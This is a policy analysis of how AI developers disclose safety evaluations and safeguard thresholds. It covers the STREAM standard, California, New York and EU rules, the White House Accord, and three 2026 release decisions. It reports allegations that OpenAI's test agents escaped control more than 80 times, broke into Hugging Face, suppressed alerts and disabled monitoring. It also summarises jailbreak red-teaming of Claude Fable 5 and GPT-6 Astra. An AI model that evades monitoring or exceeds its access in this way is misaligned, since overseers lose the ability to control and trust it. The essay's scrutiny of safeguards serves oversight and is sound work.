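### Results with safeguards on and off

Item 3 includes both kinds of result because either alone can mislead. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) makes this argument with four combinations of results.

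A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests poses little risk. If it lacks the abilities but answers the requests, it may still be safe to release, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model. A model that has the abilities and reliably refuses may be safe to offer on the company's own servers, but not for download, since users could remove the refusals. If a model has the abilities and often complies, the company needs stronger safeguards before any release.

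Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions innocuous enough that the models almost always answered. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, closer to what someone making a chemical weapon would ask. A filter kept the 39 requests it classed as unsafe, and an automated grader judged the answers.

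| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Dangerous requests answered | Decision if 60% accuracy is too high | Decision if up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen the safeguards before any release | Release, but strengthen the safeguards for future models |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Release only on the company's servers | Release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Release, perhaps even for download | Release |
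| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Release, perhaps even for download | Release |

To check a developer's release decision, readers need the model's ability score, its compliance score and the risk threshold. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on ability alone, and o1 looks no worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone. The decision also depends heavily on the threshold, since the same results make GPT-4o unfit for release under one threshold and acceptable under the other.

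The case study is only an illustration, as Bowen and colleagues say. A model that answered five of the 39 requests might have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 5% to 27%. GPT-4o was probably more compliant than the others, but the test can't rank the other three. Multiple-choice chemistry questions are also a poor test of the practical work of making a weapon.

In the same paper, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had disclosed by early 2025. OpenAI's report on o1 compared results with and without safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but gave neither a refusal rate nor results from a version without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, but didn't report how often it still refused or any results with safeguards on. Meta published only one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological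 and nuclear risks, stating that it had found no meaningful uplift. Disclosure has improved since then, at least at OpenAI, which published Astra's cyber scores in both the default setting and the one for vetted defenders.

For a model like Astra, whose abilities are already dangerous, readers need to know both how often attackers will get through its safeguards and what they will gain. If a model can't do the harm even with its safeguards off, one could argue that reporting this is enough, since its refusal rate hardly matters to the release decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that the rate still helps the company and policymakers plan for more capable models. That's a good reason to collect the rate, but a weaker reason to make publishing it a condition of release.

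Another objection is that testing without safeguards creates a security risk. Companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have to build an unrestricted version for these tests, and somebody could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with restricted access and good security.

### What to borrow from the biology standard

Publishing the right items doesn't help much if they are too vague to interpret. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

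STREAM rates only how well a developer describes its tests. A report on a dangerous model with bad tests could score well if it gave readers enough information to see the faults. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

They believe it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend the standard to cyber. Several criteria would need little change.

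- The attacker and the attack. STREAM's example is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A cyber report might describe a novice who wants to extort small companies.
- The deciding score. Developers should say which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks an ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one example, a score below 60% rules out expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, because novices score 60%. A higher score only means that more testing is needed. Similarly, a model that can't write exploits that beginners can write is unlikely to manage harder ones.
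- The test conditions. These include the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance from the model. For cyber, developers should add the tools, computing budget and type of account.
- The spread of results. Developers should give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty as well as typical scores. The best run matters more for an exploit than for a quiz, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one that works.
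- The interpretation. Developers should say what evidence would show that their conclusion was wrong, how long they had to study the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements.

Other criteria need adapting. STREAM has six criteria on grading, including how often human graders agree, because it is designed for tests in which the model answers questions. In a cyber test, a program can check whether an exploit runs, so it would be more useful to report how staff looked for cheating. Under STREAM, reports should also include human scores for comparison. Cyber evaluators could instead give the time a professional needs for the same task.

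STREAM also requires all the information to be in one document. This would help with cyber releases, since anyone checking the Astra decision had to combine a framework, a system card and a separate post. Readers are more likely to miss a gap when the evidence is scattered.

The standard is much less useful for safeguards. Its first version covers sets of test questions, and McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. A developer could therefore earn a perfect score without saying how long anyone tried to jailbreak the model. Items 4 to 6 of the minimum disclosure need their own criteria, covering details such as the testers' skills, their budget and the number of independent attempts. UK AISI's template for safeguard evaluations is a better starting point for those criteria.

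### Reasons for withholding, and partial remedies

Developers have four main reasons to withhold some of this information. Each justifies less secrecy than it might first seem to.

The strongest reason to withhold details of a jailbreak is that a criminal could use a working one immediately. But the developer can publish the number of hours it took and its success rate at release, and describe the method if it later repairs the weakness. STREAM gives an example of a redacted test question that hides the pathogen and the procedure but still shows what the model had to do and how difficult the question was. A developer reporting a cyber test could similarly withhold the name of a browser but say that the model had to find an unknown flaw without the source code.

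A published test may also become useless, because later models can learn the answers. Developers can avoid this by keeping the tasks private, as with a classified benchmark, and publishing only the threshold score. A developer could deposit the threshold with an outside organisation before testing starts, then publish it with the results. Readers would then know that the developer hadn't moved it after seeing the scores. The developer would still need new tasks for its next model, because staff who knew the threshold could otherwise train the model to score just below it.

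Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold the design of a classifier, but a competitor would learn little of value from how much risk a company accepts. If a figure is sensitive, the developer can give a range, but the range should show whether the safeguard meets the threshold. For example, if jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, a reported rate of "between 0.5% and 2%" doesn't show whether the safeguard meets that requirement. Reporting "below 1%" does, without disclosing a lower bound.

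Legal exposure is the hardest reason to deal with. A court can check whether a developer has met a precise requirement, and California can already fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Vague wording is safer for the company, although it can lead to disputes, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Candid disclosures can also give opponents evidence. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

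A developer can reduce this exposure by publishing both a target and what it will do if it misses. For example, it might aim to keep jailbreaks below 1% and promise to restrict the model within 48 hours if tests show a higher rate. It would then break its promise only if it failed to restrict the model in time. Legislators could help by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report a miss. Vague reassurance also carries legal risk, since the same complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

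For details that can't be public, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the developer give its full methods and results confidentially to a government institute, which would write a summary for the system card. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer write its own report, as long as an independent organisation reads the omitted details and adds a statement about them. Neither proposal requires many new arrangements. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as government institutes.

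An institute's own summary is the better option when one is available, because the company has less control over the wording. But the institute must be free to publish, and the US centre has stopped publishing its research. If an outside reader writes only that they received the full report, the statement is almost worthless. It would be much more useful for them to write that they had studied the omitted pages, repeated 20 of the 300 attempts, and agreed that the evidence supported the published limit.

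Bowen and colleagues also propose a fallback in which companies that won't publish scores report only whether a model crossed each threshold. This works if the threshold is public. Even then, readers can't tell a model that scored 59% against a 60% threshold from one that scored 20%, so they get no warning that the next model will probably cross the threshold.

### What the laws require

Existing rules require parts of the minimum disclosure, but they give some of it only to regulators.

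| Rule | What the developer files, and who reads it | What the public sees | Must the developer state a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services reads them | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | It must describe how it sets capability thresholds. It need not state a risk threshold |
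| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, to the state | The company's safety framework | Broadly as in California |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The framework and a detailed report on each model. The EU's AI Office reads them | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | It must set measurable levels based on capability, and explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable |
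| The White House Accord (2026) | No filing with the government. The company's auditors and a board committee receive reports | No report on models or tests | No |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have very large models and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its redaction rule is close to item 8. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. An outsider who finds an unexplained gap in a framework can therefore ask the company which of the permitted reasons applies.

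SB 53 is weaker on cyber misuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, no matter who uses it. It also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital seems to fall outside that definition, even if the damage exceeds the law's threshold of $1 billion. A developer could therefore comply with the law and still publish little about the safeguards that matter most in such a case.

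Under the EU code, the developer has to justify why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including its safety margin. This is the closest any of these rules comes to items 4 and 6. The second draft of the code also called for comparing a model's risk with and without its safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues noted. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary, so a European official might be able to retrace the argument for a release when an independent researcher can't. The code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

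None of these rules requires a developer to publish a number for the risk it accepts. California requires developers to publish their frameworks but largely lets them decide what to include, while the EU requires more content but less public disclosure. A better law would require developers to file everything the EU asks for in full, and to publish a version that keeps every threshold and result unless they can justify removing it.

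### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

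The companies later agreed to some deadlines. CNA reported that, after the meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

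In this schedule, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor could use the time in between to argue for strict standards, but might also begin work without knowing what the controls have to achieve. The committee meeting and the standards have the same deadline, so the committee could also meet before the standards are ready.

A more serious weakness in the wording is that it lets the company set the standard for its own audit. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". If the company designed a monitor to catch 80% of attackers and it does, the auditor can give a favourable report without considering whether the other 20% pose an acceptable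 risk. The passages on internal controls also focus on what models can do and how they behave. They mention cybersecurity, but don't specifically require a company to stop customers from misusing a model.

The audits will also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. One company's auditor might spend a month attacking the safeguards while another's reads policy documents, and both could conclude that the controls work. Since the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits, outsiders might never learn of the difference. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and could use those meetings to agree on a public summary for every audit. The summary should give at least the auditor's method, the standard applied and any serious failures.

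### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The case concerns what a company tells the public about its safeguards, and how much it must tell a regulator after an incident. It won't settle whether Astra's safeguards stop criminals, because it involves experimental models that acted on their own.

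The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

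If these allegations are true, they weaken the assumption that good security makes it safe to test without safeguards. Developers still need to run such tests, but they should disclose how they contained the model and whether it ever got out. A short addition to item 3 of the minimum disclosure could cover this, and would have been more informative than a general assurance of constant oversight.

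During the state's investigation, OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. With only the total, investigators can't tell whether most of the incidents were trivial or several resembled the Hugging Face attack. A table giving each incident's date, cause and severity, and how long OpenAI took to notice it, would answer much of that question without revealing how to repeat an attack.

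OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and hasn't found another incident as severe. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because OpenAI could have held several briefings and still withheld most of the details.

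Bonta's two claims use general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 between them, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking court orders that would change how the company operates. No court has ruled on the allegations.

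Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal test results and messages about whether to continue could become public, though a court may keep some of them confidential. Much of that evidence may never come out if the two sides settle before trial.

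## Three release decisions of 2026 examined

A lawsuit may reveal the evidence behind a company's decisions long after it made them. Outsiders who want to judge a release sooner can ask five questions about each one: what threshold the developer stated, what evidence it published, what outsiders tested, what they can conclude, and which missing fact would answer the remaining questions.

The three decisions are Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June, which the US government interrupted after three days; OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September; and Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November, to hold back new models.

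### Claude Fable 5: the launch claims

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the safety of Fable 5 depended heavily on its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block more requests that were probably harmless than at any earlier launch.

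Anthropic stated two standards for these safeguards. In the system card, it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Three days after launch, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that layered defences made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

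The second standard is one of marginal risk, but Anthropic didn't say how large a difference from existing models would still count as "comparable".

The public evidence was mostly a summary of red-teaming. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also said the tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. But it didn't say how many independent attempts were made, and the comparison with earlier models would need similar tests on each of them.

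AISI's testers had got some harmful answers within a few hours, but on 12 June Anthropic said it hadn't received any disclosure of a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Both accounts can be true if the answers AISI got gave an attacker nothing that weaker models wouldn't. Anthropic said the jailbreaks disclosed to it provided no "Mythos-specific uplift", but an outsider would need AISI's transcripts to know whether that was also true of the answers AISI got.

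### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) noted that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

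According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security authorities without explaining the concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of one possible narrow jailbreak. The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order, and later identified the report as Amazon's.

It's also unclear what standard officials applied. Only ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had called for a secret cyber threshold, but that threshold concerns a model's abilities, and the dispute was about safeguards.

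### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic argued, with good evidence, that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing that other models couldn't find. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and eight reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 wouldn't have stopped them from getting help finding these flaws.

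On 12 June, the company said the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It didn't mention the exploit demonstration until 30 June. The later tests covered the exploit too, so the omission doesn't undermine the comparison with other models. But a statement written within hours of an order is a poor basis for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

Weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the report couldn't show whether the same technique would work on tasks that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. This could mean that someone tried the technique on harder tasks and it failed, or only that Amazon's report didn't include harder tasks.

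Officials had some reason to act before they knew the answer, because attackers can use a new exploit immediately. Within three days of launch, they knew of a way past the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. The model was available to hundreds of millions of people. Officials may also have had classified information. Suspending access while they investigated would have been a sensible precaution if they suspected the technique extended to more dangerous work.

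The directive was poorly suited to that concern, however. It would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, and American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. The letter's lack of detail also made it harder for Anthropic to fix the problem or show that officials were mistaken. The interruption also hurt legitimate users. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic had highlighted an early test in which the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months.

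Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases from every frontier developer, because all their safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. That follows if the government required safeguards to have no narrow jailbreaks. But the government hadn't explained its standard, so Anthropic was partly guessing at what it was arguing against. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

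*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Officials therefore seem to have had a wider concern about powerful models, although the request to OpenAI was not an order like the one Anthropic received. The request counts against a political motive, which some readers may suspect because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude.

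### How Fable 5 returned

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress". On 30 June, Anthropic announced in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

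The terms for Fable 5's return are less clear than the dates. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the administration said during the suspension that the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He called this impossible because nobody can separate offensive from defensive skill so finely. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time, so a narrow fix was possible. But it also blocks more harmless requests, which is a milder form of the drawback he had predicted.

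When it announced the return, Anthropic also made four commitments to the government.

- Designated officials will get expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will help them run tests before broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards so that they can test them.
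- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not say that the government had required any of them. An administration source told Axios that the company "has worked positively with the government". Both that remark and Lutnick's letter attribute the change to better cooperation, and neither states a risk threshold that Fable 5 had to meet.

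Outsiders can conclude that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and that Anthropic repaired the weakness. But they don't know whether the bypass, used against the original safeguards, worked on tasks that other models couldn't do, so they can't conclude that the original release was safe enough or that the suspension was unnecessary. If the bypass did work on such tasks, the suspension was prudent; otherwise, the government took a widely used model offline for more than two weeks over help that was available elsewhere. CAISI may already know whether it did, because it tested both the original and the repaired safeguards.

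### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level for cyber. This was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began showing advanced abilities in biology.

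OpenAI also introduced stricter controls on Astra's development, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and monitoring for risky actions. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet them. These controls make it harder for someone to steal the model, or for the model to cause damage during testing, but outsiders can learn little from them about whether a customer could misuse the finished product.

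On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and on 3 September it began releasing the model with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. This raises the question of whether OpenAI followed its April 2025 framework, in which it promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified a safeguard standard.

If that promise applied as soon as OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI should have halted all further development in August. The pause it announced with the warning covered only work that did not meet the new controls. If the promise applied only after a formal classification, no halt was required, because OpenAI published the classification and the safeguard standard in the same post. The second reading is defensible, but it would let a developer avoid a halt by delaying the classification until its standard was ready.

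Astra's successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system are fairly good evidence for the classification itself. Two systems are fewer than the "many" in OpenAI's threshold, so OpenAI may have applied it more cautiously than the wording required, or relied on further tests. A company has less reason to exaggerate a rating that brings restrictions, although a Critical rating is also an advertisement for the model's capabilities.

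### What Astra's test results cover

The evidence on Astra's safeguards is harder to interpret because different tests had different safeguards switched on.

| Result | Safeguards in place | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed 92% of exploit-writing tasks and 76.9% of simulated attacks | Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders | What an attacker could do with a stolen vetted account |
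| Refused 91.5% of hostile cyber prompts | Refusal training, with classifiers off | The strength of one layer |
| Completed 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks and 7.4% of simulated attacks | Default setting | What ordinary users get if they don't try a jailbreak |
| Four contracted firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | Safeguards tested through a special interface | How well the safeguards resist skilled outsiders |
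| OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits | Safeguards before OpenAI added mitigations | How well they resist attackers with inside knowledge and large computing resources |

The default results are the most direct evidence about what the public can do with Astra. A test with the classifiers off, whether OpenAI or UK AISI runs it, can't show how hard the released product is to jailbreak.

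Astra completed 7.4% of the simulated attacks even without a jailbreak. OpenAI may allow those tasks because they resemble ordinary security work, or the safeguards may have missed them. OpenAI could clarify which by listing the completed tasks in general terms, without publishing the attacks.

The internal jailbreaks suggest how much an attacker might have to spend. One part of OpenAI's search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, which is too much for a novice but affordable for a government or a rich criminal group. An outside attacker might need to spend more, because OpenAI's testers had better access, or less, because a cheaper search might also have succeeded.

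OpenAI had said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. Those evaluations would help check the Critical classification. To check the release decision, outsiders also need to test the safeguards, as the four contracted firms did.

Outsiders can conclude that the default safeguards withhold most of Astra's offensive ability from users who don't try to evade them, and that finding a serious jailbreak probably takes considerable skill or computing power. They can't tell whether the safeguards met OpenAI's requirement to "robustly prevent" misuse, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much effort the safeguards had to withstand. The jailbreaks its own staff found might have been acceptable if the safeguards had to resist only a $10,000 attack, but if they had to resist a $1 million attack, the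 same jailbreaks were a failure that called for a full retest after the repairs.

### The models OpenAI held back and replaced

A decision to withhold a model can also help outsiders estimate a developer's risk threshold. A release implies a lower limit on the threshold, and withholding a model because of its risk implies an upper limit, if both decisions concern the same kind of risk.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over concerns its researchers raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a planned release. It doesn't put an upper limit on the original Astra's misuse risk, because the concern was unauthorised behaviour by the model itself.

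According to thezvi's *AI #197*, GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's latest frontier model by early December. Anyone applying the September results to it must first establish which safeguards OpenAI has changed and whether the new model is more capable.

### Anthropic's November delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower AI development and described what Anthropic was already doing. News reports combined three separate decisions in different ways.

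- Training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks.
- Public release. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- Internal use. It limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

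WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* show that the six weeks and the January date apply to the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release. A reader of that account might expect the held-back models in January, but the reports give no date for lifting the release pause.

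The release pause is the decision most relevant to misuse. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is useful evidence that Anthropic has a standard for its safeguards and will delay a product that doesn't meet it. But the quoted passage doesn't give the standard, the test result or the names of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers narrowly missed the standard or fell far short of it.

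The pause is also hard to observe from outside. Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the essay. The pause could still have covered other, more capable models, or begun after those releases. Unless outsiders know which models Anthropic held back and when, they can't tell which products the classifiers delayed.

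### What "satisfied" would mean

Anthropic says it may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. It wants to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and is improving its training data. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and is moving more than 100 others.

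Most of these measure effort. Moving 100 people doesn't show that a thief would now fail to copy the weights. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious or how many remain. A clearer goal would be, for example, that a hired team with an ordinary employee's access tries for a month to copy the weights and fails.

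Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify even the delay, because only the company knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough. The second point is stronger. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, as the commentary notes, had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the filing is reasonable evidence that a delay took place, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Anthropic has made enough progress to end the delay.

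Anthropic says the training delay was a precaution and not a response to an incident, but outsiders can't confirm this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. Soon afterwards, according to thezvi, Anthropic joined other companies and the US government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. That makes the subject worth following, but it isn't evidence that a breakthrough caused the delay.

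The stock market's reaction doesn't settle whether Anthropic was sincere. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. But Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them. A delay can also benefit both safety and a company's reputation. Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

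### Who could check Anthropic's progress

METR is the best-placed outsider, and its role at Anthropic has grown well beyond the three-week test in March. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

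That access could let METR check whether the new controls are in place and perhaps when training starts. It would be less useful for checking whether Anthropic should be satisfied, unless METR also knew what the company had set out to achieve. The restriction on customer data might also make customer misuse harder to investigate.

METR studied Anthropic's development from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers had less evidence to check it against.

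Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons and needs approval to publish its findings. Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, is expected to do work that includes adversarial testing, which is more relevant to the problem with the misuse classifiers. That partnership was still at an early stage. Johnson describes all three organisations as having "employee-like access", but according to NDTV only METR has it.

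Amodei's proposed legislation would partly replace the company's judgement. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block training or release if the risks were unacceptable. He suggested that the federal testing centre could decide when a pause was warranted, though it would first need stable leadership and far more money. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they were good enough. Without an answer, regulators could end up with a standard as vague as Anthropic's "satisfied".

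Anthropic could make its January decision easier to check without waiting for a law. It could give METR a list of conditions for starting training, along with the tests for meeting them, and let METR report which ones Anthropic had met. For the release pause, it could set a similar condition for the classifiers, such as a skilled team attacking them for 200 hours without finding a working exploit. Readers could then argue about whether 200 hours was enough.

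For now, outsiders can conclude that Anthropic has probably delayed a training run and that it considers its classifiers too weak for at least some new models. They don't know the conditions for ending each pause.

### The three cases compared

| Question | Claude Fable 5, June | GPT-6 Astra, September | Anthropic's delays, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What threshold was stated? | Classifiers should withstand several days of expert attack, and risks should be "comparable" to those of existing models. The government's standard for the recall is unclear | Safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Anthropic must be "satisfied" before training starts. Classifiers must meet an unspecified standard before release |
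| What evidence was public? | Summaries of red-teaming, AISI's interim results, and Anthropic's comparison with other models | Capability and refusal scores in several settings, and a summary of jailbreak tests | A list of security and alignment work, staff moves and an admission that the classifiers fell short |
| What did outsiders test? | AISI attacked the launch safeguards, Amazon found a bypass, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair | Four contracted firms tried to jailbreak the model | METR studied the pace of development, but no public test shows whether either pause should end |
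| What can outsiders conclude? | The known outputs of the bypass added little to what other models offered. Whether the recall was justified remains open | Default safeguards withhold most offensive ability from ordinary use. Whether they resist a determined attacker well enough remains open | A training delay probably took place, and Anthropic judged its classifiers too weak for some new models |
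| Which missing fact would settle it? | Whether the bypass worked on tasks that other models couldn't do | How much attacker effort the safeguards had to withstand | The tests and scores that would end each pause |
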